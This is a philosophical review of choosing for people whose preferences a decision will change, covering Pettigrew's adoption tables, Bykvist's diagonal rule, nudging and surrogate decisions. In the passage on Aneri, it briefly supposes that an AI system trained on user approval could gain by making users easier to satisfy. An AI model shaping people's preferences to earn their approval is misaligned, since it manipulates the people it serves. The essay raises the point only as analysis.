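# Deciding for people whose preferences the decision will change

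## The problem and the terms it needs

Some decisions, such as adopting a child, emigrating, marrying or entering a profession, can change what the affected person wants. Whoever makes such a decision must choose whether to serve the preferences the person has before it or those she may have afterwards. Bricker, in *Prudence* (1980), traced the difficulty to the idea of looking after one's life as a whole. Judging how well a whole life goes for someone requires an account of what she considers good, and her views of the good at different times may conflict radically.

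Philosophers most often discuss the example of becoming a parent. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, writes that he had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt. He valued time with his friends and expected to dislike losing it. But he had also watched friends become parents, and for some of them time with the child had overtaken time with friends, though they liked their friends no less. So he could foresee that adopting might give him values that fitted a parent's life better than his present ones did. It is not obvious whether he should count that in favour of adopting. (The question is only whether parenthood would be good for the parent. Whether it would be good for the child, or morally right, is a separate matter.)

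Someone else can also make the choice, or influence it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a government that nudges a child-free person into adopting. A nudge changes how options are presented but leaves all of them open, as when a cafeteria menu lists the healthy dishes first. The new parent bonds with the child and is glad to have been nudged. Pettigrew's first reaction is that the nudge was still illegitimate, but it can pass the test he then proposes, which gives weight to both the parent's earlier and later values.

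### Preferences, utilities and selves

A preference is an attitude that ranks one outcome above another. When the strength of a preference matters, numbers called utilities represent it. Doubling all of a person's utilities and adding 1 gives numbers that describe her equally well, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit gives numbers that describe the same temperatures. Because such conversions keep the gaps between utilities in proportion, it makes sense to claim that the gap between two outcomes is twice the gap between two others, but not that she values one outcome four times as much as another.

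Preference change here means a change in what a person ultimately wants. It differs from learning facts and from learning what an experience is like. A learner driver who discovers that extra lessons will not help her pass the test stops wanting the lessons, but she wants to pass as much as ever. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Problem of Transformative Experience* explains the second difference with the philosopher L. A. Paul's example of durian, a fruit that some people find delicious and others compare to rotting flesh. A person who has never eaten durian cannot imagine how it will taste to her. She learns this from the first bite, and may want exactly the same things from food afterwards. Someone who becomes a parent can learn what parenthood is like and also come to want new things. A diagnosis of serious illness gives a patient information and sometimes also changes what she cares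 about.

Changes of taste are harder to classify. Pettigrew describes someone who enjoys lemon sorbet at the start of the week and dark chocolate ice cream by Friday, and who must order on Monday for a Friday delivery. He should obviously order the chocolate, because he wants the pleasure of eating throughout and only the food that gives him that pleasure changes. Describing every apparent preference change this way wouldn't remove the problem. We could say that a new parent has always wanted to live in a way she endorses, and now endorses a different way of living. But what she endorses has changed, and somebody still has to choose between the life she endorses before adopting and the life she would endorse afterwards.

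In this report, the earlier self is the person before a preference change, and the later self is the same person afterwards. These terms do not imply two people. In *Diachronic or Counterfactual*, Moreno (2025) likewise uses "selves" for versions of one person with different attitudes, each lasting as long as those attitudes do. A proxy is whoever decides on another person's behalf, such as a parent, a doctor, a government or an AI system.

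### Happy Parent and Unhappy Parent

In his paper on nudging, Pettigrew gives illustrative numbers for two versions of the adoption choice, assuming for simplicity that anyone who applies to adopt succeeds. Each number is a local utility, which measures how much a person values a whole possible life according to her preferences at a particular time.

In Happy Parent, a person who mildly prefers to stay child-free would come to value parenthood enormously.

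| Happy Parent | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After not adopting | 12 | 8 |

In Unhappy Parent, a person who expects a great deal from either life, and slightly more from parenthood, would find parenthood a severe disappointment.

| Unhappy Parent | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 120 | 128 |
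| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

Each row shows how one self rates both lives, and therefore which life she prefers. In the middle row of Happy Parent, for instance, someone who has adopted rates her life as a parent at 128 and the child-free life she gave up at 4. Her ranking of the two lives reversed after she adopted. In Unhappy Parent, every self ranks parenthood first.

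A column gives all the views of a single life, but one number in each column belongs to a self who never exists if that life comes about. If the person in Happy Parent adopts, nobody ever holds the attitudes in the bottom row. The people who live the parent's life value it at 8 and then at 128, while those who live the child-free life value it at 12 throughout. In Unhappy Parent, the value of the parent's life starts at 128 and drops to 12, while that of the child-free life stays at 120. Adopting therefore does better when we compare the lives row by row, but staying child-free does better when we compare the columns. Pettigrew favours the comparison by columns, because he thinks it is better to slightly regret missing a life one ranks a little higher than to live a life one values very little.

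His verdict depends on the easily missed assumption that strength of feeling can be compared between rows. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, points out that a similar grid does not by itself license such comparisons. Bykvist's version has no row for the time before the decision, because he supposes that a person's attitudes stay constant throughout each possible life. In Unhappy Parent, doubling both numbers in the middle row, 8 and 12, and adding 104 gives 120 and 128, exactly the row above. If each row had its own scale, the table would therefore record no preference change, and the disappointed parent would be indistinguishable from the hopeful applicant. The case exists only if 12 after adopting and 120 after not adopting are measured on the same scale. The preference change in Happy Parent would remain even without a common scale, because this kind of rescaling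 cannot undo a reversed ranking.

### Three patterns

In Bykvist's career case, a philosopher chooses between a teaching post in Oxford and life in Sweden as a professional folk fiddler. He will prefer whichever life he chooses. The same is true in Happy Parent, where the parent is glad to be a parent (128 against 4) and the person who stays child-free is content with that (12 against 8). Pettigrew calls such choices self-reinforcing, following Hare and Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015).

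In the opposite pattern, each option produces a self who regrets it. The standard example is the marriage case, which Bykvist set out in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) and developed in a paper the following year. A person knows that if she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find her own wanting, and prefer to be single. If she stays single, she will have easier standards and prefer to be married. One of Bykvist's grids fits the case, with positive numbers for a life she favours and negative numbers for one she disfavours. If married, she rates married life at −2 and single life at 0. If single, she rates married life at 8 and single life at 6. She will wish for the other option whatever she does, but she will still like her life if she is single, whereas she will dislike it if she is married. Hare and Hedden call such choices self-frustrating.

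A third pattern concerns how many of the options change the preferences, and it can overlap with the other two. In both adoption tables the bottom row repeats the top one, so only adopting changes the preferences. Pettigrew's Aneri faces a similar choice between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Police work would gradually make her value conformity more and self-direction less, while conservation work would leave her as she is. Even when only one option changes the preferences, we need an argument for treating the other as a neutral default and the person's present preferences as the natural standard for judging both. Refusing to adopt also settles which self will exist later, since it leaves the person with the old preferences.

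In Unhappy Parent, the parent endorses having adopted, and the person who stays child-free slightly regrets not adopting, but the child-free person is more satisfied. The case therefore fits neither of the first two patterns.

Preferences can also change regardless of what anyone decides. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, wants part of his pension to go to charity but expects that when he retires he will want it to go to his children. He cannot prevent this change, so he can only decide whether to bind his later self now.

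### Why maximising expected utility gives no answer yet

The standard theory of rational choice tells a person to pick the option with the highest expected utility. She lists the possible states of the world, judges how probable each one is if she takes a given option, multiplies each probability by the utility of the resulting outcome, and adds up:

$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \,\|\, a)\, U(a \,\&\, s)$

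Here $a$ is an option, $s$ is a state of the world, $P(s \,\|\, a)$ is the probability of $s$ supposing she takes $a$, and $U$ is her utility function. The formula uses a single utility function, but Happy Parent has more than one candidate for it.

Suppose an application to adopt has an even chance of success and a failed applicant stays child-free. By the preferences held before the decision, applying is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 12 = 10 and not applying is worth 12, so she should not apply. By the preferences of someone who has adopted, applying is worth ½ × 128 + ½ × 4 = 66 and not applying is worth 4, so she should apply. Better probabilities would not resolve the disagreement, because the two calculations differ only in their utilities. The theory has no further rule for choosing between the two sets of preferences. Pettigrew lists some possibilities: the values held at the time of the decision,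 those held when its effects arrive, those held longest, or a combination of all of these.

A defender of the standard theory can reply that there is no real problem, because a person should use her present utilities, which already cover everything she cares about now, including how much she cares about what she will want later. Pettigrew accepts that this works if utilities merely summarise a person's overall ranking of her options, since the ranking then comes first and already includes any concern for her later self. He rejects this understanding of utility because he wants a theory that people can use while they are still making up their minds. Someone deliberating about adoption has no finished ranking to consult. She knows roughly what she values now and what she would come to value, and has to get from there to a decision. Even if the defender is right about what utilities are, the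 reply doesn't help her do that. Pettigrew proposes deciding by a weighted average of the local utilities.

### Deciding for someone else

A person who chooses to adopt changes her own preferences and lives with the effects, but when a proxy decides, one party causes the change and another undergoes it. This makes it harder to apply a distinction that defenders of nudging rely on. Means paternalists think a government may help people towards ends they already have, while ends paternalists think it may also direct them to better ones. A government that nudges someone into adopting moves her towards an end she lacks, knowing that adopting will give her that end. Afterwards it can truthfully describe the nudge as help with what she wants. Some people also want to direct their own lives, mistakes included, and they can be glad of a choice without being glad that somebody steered them into it.

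A proxy who aims to satisfy a person's preferences may also be tempted to change them, since getting her to want what she will receive anyway may be much easier than giving her what she wants. Bykvist gives a crude example. If a theory counts every satisfied want as a benefit, and treats wanting something as preferring it to its absence, then giving people a desire not to have headaches improves the life of everyone whose head isn't aching. He avoids this by counting only what a person positively favours, since most people are neutral about not having a headache. But a proxy could still instil real enthusiasm for things that are easy to supply.

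Aneri's choice raises the same worry in a more realistic setting. Police work would fit her altered values very slightly better than conservation work fits her present ones. A rule that scores each moment by what she endorses at that moment therefore favors police work, however much her values would have to change. Pettigrew objects that this ignores her current values altogether, and he doubts that someone who would give up any value for a more easily satisfied one really values anything. When Aneri decides for herself, her present values count against the change, but a proxy may not share them. If others judge the proxy by how satisfied Aneri later is, it has a reason to prefer that she become easier to satisfy. An AI system trained on its user's approval could be in the same position.

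Some of these changes are harmless. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a diner chooses between two menus. One offers a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, followed by the sorbet. The other offers a pill that makes him hate dark chocolate ice cream, followed by the ice cream. He should plainly choose the first. But only his tastes are at stake, and he picks the menu himself. If a cafeteria secretly put the first pill in his soup, he would enjoy the sorbet just as much but still have grounds for complaint.

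Proxies also have to predict, and they often predict badly. *Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision Making*, a review of psychological research, finds that people often make choices for others that those others would not make for themselves. This matters in medicine, where the law may expect a surrogate, the person who decides for an incapacitated patient, to make the choice the patient would have made. AI might predict better. *Meta-surrogate decision making and artificial intelligence* (2022), an editorial in the Journal of Medical Ethics, discusses a proposal to have AI predict such patients' treatment preferences from their sociodemographic characteristics. But in Happy Parent, even a perfect predictor would only supply the six numbers in the table, and the proxy would still have to choose between the rows.

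The proxy would also need the standing to act on the answer. *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates* traces one source of that standing to how a surrogate is appointed, such as when a court names a legal guardian, rather than to what the surrogate decides. A stranger who forecasts the patient's preferences well has no such authority, and a guardian who makes an honest mistake keeps some of it. When the patient can still speak for herself, doctors normally get their authority from her informed consent. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, argue that consent is inadequate when treatment may transform the patient, who has to decide jointly with a clinician who has more power and expertise. Consent given before the treatment can also come only from the patient's earlier self.

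## Measuring a person's good when preferences differ between outcomes

Preference-based theories of well-being hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that she gets what she wants. Most defenders count only preferences that are rational, autonomous and about her own life. Her good depends on what she cares about rather than on anyone else's ideals. But if she would care about different things in two possible lives, the theory needs a rule for which preferences to use in measuring how well each life goes for her.

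Theories that give preferences a smaller role have the same difficulty. Bykvist discusses endorsement theories, on which a life is good for someone when it has objective worth, such as moral or intellectual excellence, and she endorses it. Suppose married life and single life have equal objective worth, so which is better for her depends on her preferences. In the marriage case, she prefers single life if she marries and married life if she doesn't.

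### Two principles that cannot both hold

Bykvist distinguishes what a person prefers from what she favours. She favours a thing when her attitude to it, taken by itself, is positive, meaning she is motivated to bring it about, is glad when she thinks it has happened, or sees it in a good light. Someone can prefer a cold to pneumonia without favouring either. In his grids, 0 marks a neutral attitude, whereas ordinary utilities have no fixed zero.

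His argument runs on three premises:

1. A life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while living it. (Bykvist calls this World-Bound Well-Being.)
2. If she would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, then it is better for her than the other. (He calls this Dominance.)
3. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than a life that is.

Now take someone with these attitudes:

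| | Towards the first life | Towards the second life |
|---|---|---|
| While living the first life | 0 | −2 |
| While living the second life | 8 | 6 |

She would be neutral about the first life while living it, so by premise 1 it is not good for her. She would favour the second life at 6, so it is good for her. By premise 3, the first life cannot be better than the second. But she ranks the first life higher in both rows, so by premise 2 it is better. The argument uses only the signs of the numbers and their order within each row, so it works even if we cannot compare strength of feeling between rows.

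Bykvist gives up premise 2. An economist might prefer to drop premise 1 and only compare lives as better or worse, but Bykvist gives two examples against this. In the first, a person would detest both of two lives (−20 each) if she lived one of them, and love both (20 each) if she lived the other. She never prefers either life to the other, so someone who looks only at her preferences between them must call them equally good, although she would hate living one and love living the other. The second example has three lives, A, B and C. Living A, she would rank them C, A, B. Living B, she would rank them A, B, C, and living C, she would rank them B, C, A. By premise 2, A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Each of her rankings is consistent, yet a proxy who relied on premise 2 would find no best life to choose.

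Bykvist grants that knowing all the facts, including how they would feel once married, would resolve the conflict for some people by giving them the same preferences in every outcome. For example, someone who wants to be married only as long as she keeps wanting it will lose the wish when she learns that she would come to dislike marriage. But personal ideals do not usually depend on the person continuing to hold them. A person who thinks marriage is sacred may want to be married even if she would stop caring about it, so full information would not make her preferences match the ones she would have later.

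We might instead use the preferences the person will actually have. In the career case, that makes Oxford better for the philosopher if he goes to Oxford, and Sweden better if he goes to Sweden. He would then have to know which option he will take before he could tell which is best, and if he already knows that, he has nothing left to decide.

### The diagonal rule

Under the diagonal rule, Bykvist's own solution, we judge each possible life only by the preferences the person would have while living it. One life is better for her than another if she would favour the first, while living it, more than she would favour the second while living that one. A life she would favour is better than one she would be neutral about, and both are better than one she would disfavour. In the grid above, the relevant numbers are those on the diagonal, 0 and 6, so the second life is better.

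Because he assumes that attitudes stay constant throughout each life, we have to set aside the top row of both adoption tables for now and use the attitudes held after the decision. In Happy Parent, the parent would rate her life at 128 and the child-free person would rate hers at 12, so adopting is better. In Unhappy Parent, the parent would rate her life at 12 and the child-free person would rate hers at 120, so staying child-free is better, even though every self ranks parenthood first.

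The verdict on Unhappy Parent still needs a common scale, because she would favour either life and only the strength of her favouring would differ. In the marriage case the signs are enough, since she would disfavour her life if married and favour it if single. Bykvist thinks we can compare strengths too, as we do when we say that one person loves her husband more than another loves his wife. He also suggests measuring how strongly someone favours a life by how far she prefers it to something that leaves her neutral. An economist who is willing to compare the sizes of different selves' preferences would then have no reason not to compare favourings. So Bykvist's rule requires no more than its rivals do, though this doesn't explain how a proxy would take the measurement.

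His reason for the rule is that how someone would have felt about a life she never leads does not affect how good that life is for her. Bykvist had already used the same reason in *Prudence for Changing Selves* to settle what a person ought to do in her own interest. The person in the earlier example would hate both lives in one outcome and love both in the other. If she leads the second life, she loves it and has no regrets. The self who would have hated it never exists, so it is hard to see whom we would be respecting if we rated the life lower because of that self's hatred.

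Counting such attitudes also makes the value of a life depend on offers the person turns down. Suppose she would rate one career at 0 and another at 20, whichever of the two she took. Adding up both possible selves' ratings gives 0 for the first career and 40 for the second. Now suppose she is also offered a third career, and if she took it she would rate the first at 50 and the second at 5. Including this self's ratings changes the totals to 50 and 45, so the first career now ranks above the second even though she turns the third down.

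McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, accepts the solution in its broadest form: when a choice will create one of two selves with conflicting preferences, prudence recommends creating the one with more well-being. But he doubts Bykvist's way of measuring that well-being. In Bykvist's version of the marriage example, both selves would rather be married, but the married self would hate his life and the unmarried self would love his. Bykvist finds it obvious that the person should stay unmarried. McKerlie suspects that Bykvist is certain of this because he gives comparative preferences no weight against attitudes toward each life considered on its own.

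The suspicion has some force, because the cases against premise 2 show only that a shared ranking can't always decide which life is better. It might still count for something. McKerlie gives the example of someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets that he never wrote a book expressing his best ideas. Suppose we account for regret by taking the person's rating of his own life and subtracting the gap between it and his rating of the best alternative. Bykvist objects that an unattainable dream could then make a good life worse than an indifferent one. Someone who rates his life at 20 but can imagine a blissful one at 100 would score 20 − 80 = −60, while someone who rates his life at 0 and the best alternative at 20 would score 0 − 20 = −20.

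Bykvist also thinks the subtraction counts regret twice. The diagonal rule uses a person's attitude to his life as a whole, and a life spent regretting an unwritten book already includes the regret. If the regret causes no unwanted feeling, Bykvist sees no reason to think it makes the life worse. This is a good answer as long as the ratings cover whole lives. A proxy who asked only whether the man liked his job would miss his regret about the book.

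### Other outcomes and other times

The diagonal rule excludes attitudes held in other possible outcomes. Whether to exclude attitudes held at other times in the same life is a separate question. In Happy Parent, the parent's life gets a rating of 8 twice. If she adopts, the self who gives the 8 in the bottom row never exists, but the self who gives the 8 in the top row existed earlier and made the decision.

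Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, extends the diagonal approach from outcomes to times. On this view, how good a period is for someone depends only on her attitude during that period to her life in that period. He argues that a period must resonate with a person while she is living through it to be good for her, however much she looked forward to it. Moreno rejects this extension, using an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A person lives adventurously when young and quietly when old. When she is young, she loves adventure and dislikes the quiet life she will have later. When she is old, she loves the quiet life and dislikes having been adventurous.

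| | Towards her adventurous youth | Towards her quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes when young | 10 | −5 |
| Attitudes when old | −3 | 7 |

If we count only her attitude during each period towards that period (the diagonal), her youth scores 10 and her old age 7. Moreno thinks this answers neither of two sensible questions. The first is how well off she is during a period. This depends on all the attitudes she has then, so youth scores 10 − 5 = 5 and old age −3 + 7 = 4. The second is how good a period is for her. This depends on all the attitudes she ever has towards it, so youth scores 10 − 3 = 7 and old age −5 + 7 = 2.

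The objection to Bykvist concerns what the −5 represents. It could represent only that she would dislike living quietly now, while she is young. Similarly, someone who loves grapes but will later stop liking them probably doesn't care whether she eats them in old age. If all her attitudes to other periods are like this, her younger and older selves don't really disagree, and the diagonal numbers are the right ones. But the −5 could also represent that she minds, now, that her old age will be quiet. In that case her future frustrates something she wants today, and Moreno thinks it would be arbitrary to leave this out of how well off she is today.

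Bykvist offers a counterexample to scoring a period by all the attitudes held during it. Suppose a person rates her youth at −2 and her future at 2 when she is young, then rates her youth at −4 and her old age at 4 when she is old. Each period scores 0, yet her life has plainly improved, since she disliked it at first and later liked it. Moreno replies that the improvement is captured by the other score, which measures how good each period is for her and gives −6 for youth and 6 for old age. Moreno thinks any remaining sense that she must also be better off comes from interpreting her attitudes in the way that suits grapes.

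This dispute matters less than it seems for a proxy choosing between whole lives, because both sides let attitudes from other times count towards the value of the life as a whole. Moreno's two methods always give the same lifetime total, here 9. Bykvist describes a writer who finishes her most important work and falls into a coma before anyone publishes it. He thinks publication fulfils her wish and makes her life better, but does not make any period of the coma good for her. The philosopher David Velleman likewise argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the momentary well-being in a life does not in general determine the value of the whole.

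So we can use the top row of the adoption tables again. The future parent's earlier rating of 8 is part of the life she would lead if she adopted, so it can count when we assess that life. Moreno's argument gives us no reason to count the ratings of selves who never exist, because it concerns a young person who does exist and who dislikes the idea of a quiet old age.

### The abandoned wish to be a poet

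The case for counting attitudes from other times is weakest when the person has given them up. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who had always wanted to be a poet until he changed his mind. Pettigrew describes a similar case, Blandine, who for years wanted to explore the emotional side of life by playing in a band. She no longer values that side of life and is committed to studying particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their new band and a university offers her a place to study physics.

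McKerlie (2007), in *Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being*, distinguishes three views about decisions that affect a time when our values will be different. We could take both sets of values into account, decide by present values, or judge each time by the values held at that time. If Blandine's new values last, her old wish has weight only under a version of the first view that also counts past values. Yet giving it full weight would be absurd. R. M. Hare discussed a boy who wanted to be a train driver, and nobody thinks the grown man must become one because the boy wanted it.

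Parfit's distinction between desires that depend on their own persistence and desires that don't, which Bykvist also uses, explains much of this. A boy who wants to drive trains presumably wants to do it only if he will still enjoy it, so if his interest fades, nothing he wanted goes unfulfilled. But a young man who regards poetry as a calling may want to write all his life even if he stops caring about it, much as an honest person may want to stay honest even if she will one day see no point in it. If he gives up poetry, something he wanted goes unfulfilled.

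Even then, the abandoned wish is weaker than the writer's wish for publication, because in her coma she has no attitudes that could oppose it, whereas the former poet now has other plans. Suppose he once rated a later life of writing poetry at 8 and would now rate it at −4. Moreno's second method adds the two ratings, so those years count as good for him (4), though he would dislike living through them. Bykvist can say that the years would be bad but that fulfilling the old wish would still add something to the former poet's life as a whole. This description seems more natural, but it leaves open how much the old wish adds. A proxy who wants to honour a past desire therefore has to find out whether the person wanted the thing regardless of any later change of mind, and what having it would be like for them after that change.

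### An unchanging utility

A proxy could avoid choosing between a person's selves if what she fundamentally wanted stayed the same. Meta-preferences don't guarantee this, since they can change along with the preferences they are about. Pettigrew examines a proposal that a person always values the same thing, and her preferences only appear to change because different things come to provide it. Similarly, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to explain addiction and the effects of advertising while assuming that people's basic tastes stay the same.

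The proposal works well for the change of taste in the ice cream case. It also works well for Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at age ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the rides now but probably won't at ninety. He has no reason to favour his younger self's preferences, because the point of the trip is the pleasure of the person who takes it. Pettigrew compares this to choosing between currencies. If £10 is worth more than $10 on Monday but less by Friday, someone who wants pounds on Monday and dollars on Friday has wanted purchasing power throughout.

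It is harder to say what Aneri would value throughout a police career. Pettigrew's best candidate is getting what she endorses, which leads back to scoring each moment by what she endorses then and adding up the scores. This method is substantive and treats all her selves alike. It is also the diagonal approach applied moment by moment.

Pettigrew objects that such a rule ignores Aneri's current values, and also tests it on Chinara, who is deciding whether to write a novel. While writing it, she would want very much to have written a book, but would care little for the daily work or for a half-finished manuscript. Once she finished, she would no longer care about having written one. She would never get anything that she endorsed at the time, so writing the novel scores nothing under the rule. But surely it's rational for her to spend each day working towards what she values most that day.

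A defender can reply that we should score how much Chinara values her whole life at each moment, rather than how much she values that moment. Each day of writing would then contribute the high value she gives, on that day, to a life in which she completes a novel. Pettigrew does not object to this version, because it is a form of his own proposal. Chinara's local utilities still change, and only the method of adding or averaging them stays constant. The method does count Aneri's present preferences about police work, but if every period counts equally, her decades of later approval could easily outweigh them.

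### An objective standard

The other candidate for a fixed standard lies outside the person. Pettigrew considers the view, close to one defended by the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, that there is a single correct measure of how valuable each outcome is, and that people's values reflect their beliefs about it. A person's utility for an outcome is then her best estimate of its objective utility:

$U(a \,\&\, s) = \sum_i P(O_i \,\|\, a)\, O_i(a \,\&\, s)$

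Each $O_i$ is a possible objective utility function, and $P(O_i \,\|\, a)$ is the probability she gives to $O_i$ being the correct one, supposing she takes option $a$. For example, someone might be sure that a child-free life is worth 7 and think parenthood equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. She would value parenthood at 6. If having a child made her 90% confident that the right figure is 10, she would then value it at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2.

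On this view, her earlier and later selves disagree as two people might disagree about tomorrow's weather. Some new parents do say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. We also have a good idea how to handle changes of belief. If she expects parenthood to teach her that family matters more than she thinks, she should raise her estimate now. But she needn't defer to every belief she expects to have. Pettigrew's example is someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows he will soon be confident that he is floating in outer space. He has no reason to believe it now. A proxy could treat predicted changes of value the same way, by asking whether the person would be learning something or merely coming to think differently.

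Pettigrew objects that the view requires far too many objective facts about value. He accepts that some exist, such as the fact that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratch on his finger. But the view also requires facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity, whether physics is more valuable than playing in a band, and by exactly how much. Without such facts, a person who decides for a group by her own estimates of value can treat the others unfairly, however carefully she has considered their opinions. When people disagree only about the facts and share the aim of getting them right, they have no such complaint of unfairness.

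An objectivist could say that the facts exist but we are uncertain about them. That explains why people disagree, but gives no reason to believe that the value of physics can be compared exactly with the value of music. A more modest objectivist could say that objective value rules out some lives as worthless and leaves many others equally good or impossible to rank. Pettigrew mentions that a more liberal objectivism is possible if we stop requiring a single utility function. This view is easier to believe, but it can't settle the cases that raised the problem. If parenthood and a child-free life are both worthwhile and neither is objectively better, a proxy still has to ask how much the person would favour each, and at what time in her life.

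## Approval before the decision and approval afterwards

A proxy could ask someone what she thinks of the decision instead of measuring how good each life would be for her. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging in their book *Nudge* (2008), proposed a test of this kind. A nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a satnav, which has better information about the roads than the driver but lets her choose the destination. One of his examples is Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, and he is glad to get them. Another is Ted, a smoker who wishes he could stop and finally does because he can't bear the pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. Luke and Ted each approve of the nudge both beforehand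 and afterwards, so it makes no difference when we ask them. The economist Robert Sugden had doubted that many people would admit to a self-control problem like Ted's. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70 per cent said they had a self-control problem, large or small.

The test is also hypothetical. As Pettigrew interprets it, we imagine the person after the nudge, with all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needs and no irrational habits of thought, and ask whether she would approve. So somebody has to decide which habits are irrational. Suppose a government nudges a worker to raise her pension contributions from £140 to £200 a month. The extra £60 would do her more good in retirement, when she will be poorer, than it does now, but she cares much less about her retired self than about her present one. The imagined worker approves of the nudge if that is a bias, but may not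 if it is one of her values. Asking the real retiree wouldn't help, because she would welcome almost any sacrifice her younger self had made for her.

Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, complains that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of the test. One covers people like Ted, who know they have a problem. The other appeals to latent preferences, which a person would act on if she made no errors. Sugden doubts that such preferences always exist, since the layout of a cafeteria can sway even people who are making no mistake. Sunstein gives a similar example in Gretchen, who happily eats high-calorie meals until her employer moves the salads to the front, and then happily eats salad. She had no latent preference for salad that the new layout helped her act on.

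### Approval that the intervention produces

A default can create a preference where there was none. Suppose Mary's health insurance can start her on either a cheap plan with limited cover or an expensive plan with better cover, and she will prefer whichever plan she starts on and not switch. She will then approve of whichever plan the designer picks. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) reach the same conclusion about life-changing decisions. People might be happy with either option, in which case the approval test does not select one.

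In a 2019 manuscript that Pettigrew discusses, Paul and Sunstein raised the more serious objection that a nudge can change a person's values and so produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. In Happy Parent, the person whom the government nudges into adopting approves afterwards (128 against 4), so the nudge passes the test of later approval. Unlike Mary, this person had an earlier preference that the nudge overrode, and the government knew that adopting would reverse it.

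Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses a starker example from the philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist considers giving a patient shock therapy that will replace one of her philosophical beliefs with another, after which she will accept both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist can justify the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she will be glad may be that he will have treated her. Rawls concluded that her later acceptance is irrelevant. Howard thinks this goes too far, because everyone's values have some cause, and the patient might come to hold values that she can defend with her own reasons. A child who learns to love music through compulsory piano lessons isn't mistaken about music. Even so, the proxy needs some reason to trust the later approval besides the fact that it will occur.

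Sunstein concedes that it may not be entirely comforting if nudges can gain people's approval by altering what they want. He recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. But he thinks it matters whether people approve of how things turned out.

### Why later gladness can be poor evidence

People often justify their own decisions in the same way. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked and concluded that she should. This reasoning seems perfectly good, but the same form of argument can support terrible decisions.

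In Pettigrew's version of one of Harman's examples, Deborah has decided to have a baby and can try to conceive now or in three months. She currently has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, the virus will be gone and the child won't face that risk. But if she conceives now, she will love the child she has, and will prefer having had that child to having had any other, including the healthy one she would have had by waiting. So she can truthfully say that she'll be glad if she conceives now, even though she should obviously wait. In Harman's own paper, the example is a fourteen-year-old who wants to conceive now rather than when she is older and better prepared.

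Harman argues that a mother can admit it would have been better to wait and still reasonably prefer that her child exists. In Harman's view, love has not distorted the mother's judgement, and she has been neither mistaken nor misled. Her preference is reasonable because she loves a particular person. When Deborah is deciding, that person does not exist and she has no such attachment, so it is not yet reasonable for her to have that preference.

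Harman argues against a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and expects to be at least as well placed to judge then as she is now, she should have that preference already. Reasonable preferences depend partly on whom we love and what we have become, and these can change without our learning that we were wrong about anything. The principle is tempting because a similar one seems right for beliefs that a person expects to form on better evidence, but beliefs are all meant to match the truth, which stays the same in the meantime. A proxy who hopes to sort predicted changes of value into discoveries and errors therefore has a problem, since a mother's new preference may be neither.

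Gladness is good evidence about a decision when the person will be glad because the decision was a good one. Harman would be glad to have worked on her paper because working really was the better use of the evening. Deborah would be glad whichever child she had, so her gladness can't tell her when to conceive. (The two children would be different people, which raises the non-identity problem about whether conceiving now wrongs anyone, but Harman relies only on the verdict that such a mother should wait.)

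Harman lists other things besides attachment to a child that can undermine the inference. The later gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Someone considering the Army Reserves may foresee that service would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and that she would then value these traits. Harman thinks this prediction is a bad argument for joining, though she admits the fault is less obvious in this case. It would be an equally bad argument for Aneri to join the police.

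Deborah will also be glad if she waits, so her reasoning supports two incompatible conclusions. Harman thinks this doesn't fully explain what is wrong with it. If it did, Deborah could draw the weaker conclusion that both choices are reasonable, since she'll be content either way, but conceiving now isn't reasonable.

We also can't just ask which choice would leave the person more glad. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. If she had the child, she would be passionately glad of it, because she couldn't bear the thought of that child not existing. If she didn't, she would be only mildly glad of her prudence. To use made-up numbers, suppose that with five children she would rate her life at 40 and a life without the fifth at −60, while with four she would rate her life at 70 and a life with a fifth at 50. She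 would be glad of the fifth child by a margin of 100 and of her restraint by only 20, even though she would rate the life she was living higher with four. Gladness measures how much she would prefer the life she led to the one she gave up. The diagonal rule avoids the mistake by comparing her ratings of the life she would be living in each case, 70 and 40.

### Requiring approval both before and after

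Deborah's argument fails if we also require her approval before the decision, because she now prefers to wait. Pettigrew considers repairing Thaler and Sunstein's test in the same way, so that a nudge is legitimate only if the person would approve of it both beforehand and afterwards. The test depends only on whether the person would approve, so nobody has to spoil the nudge by asking them in advance.

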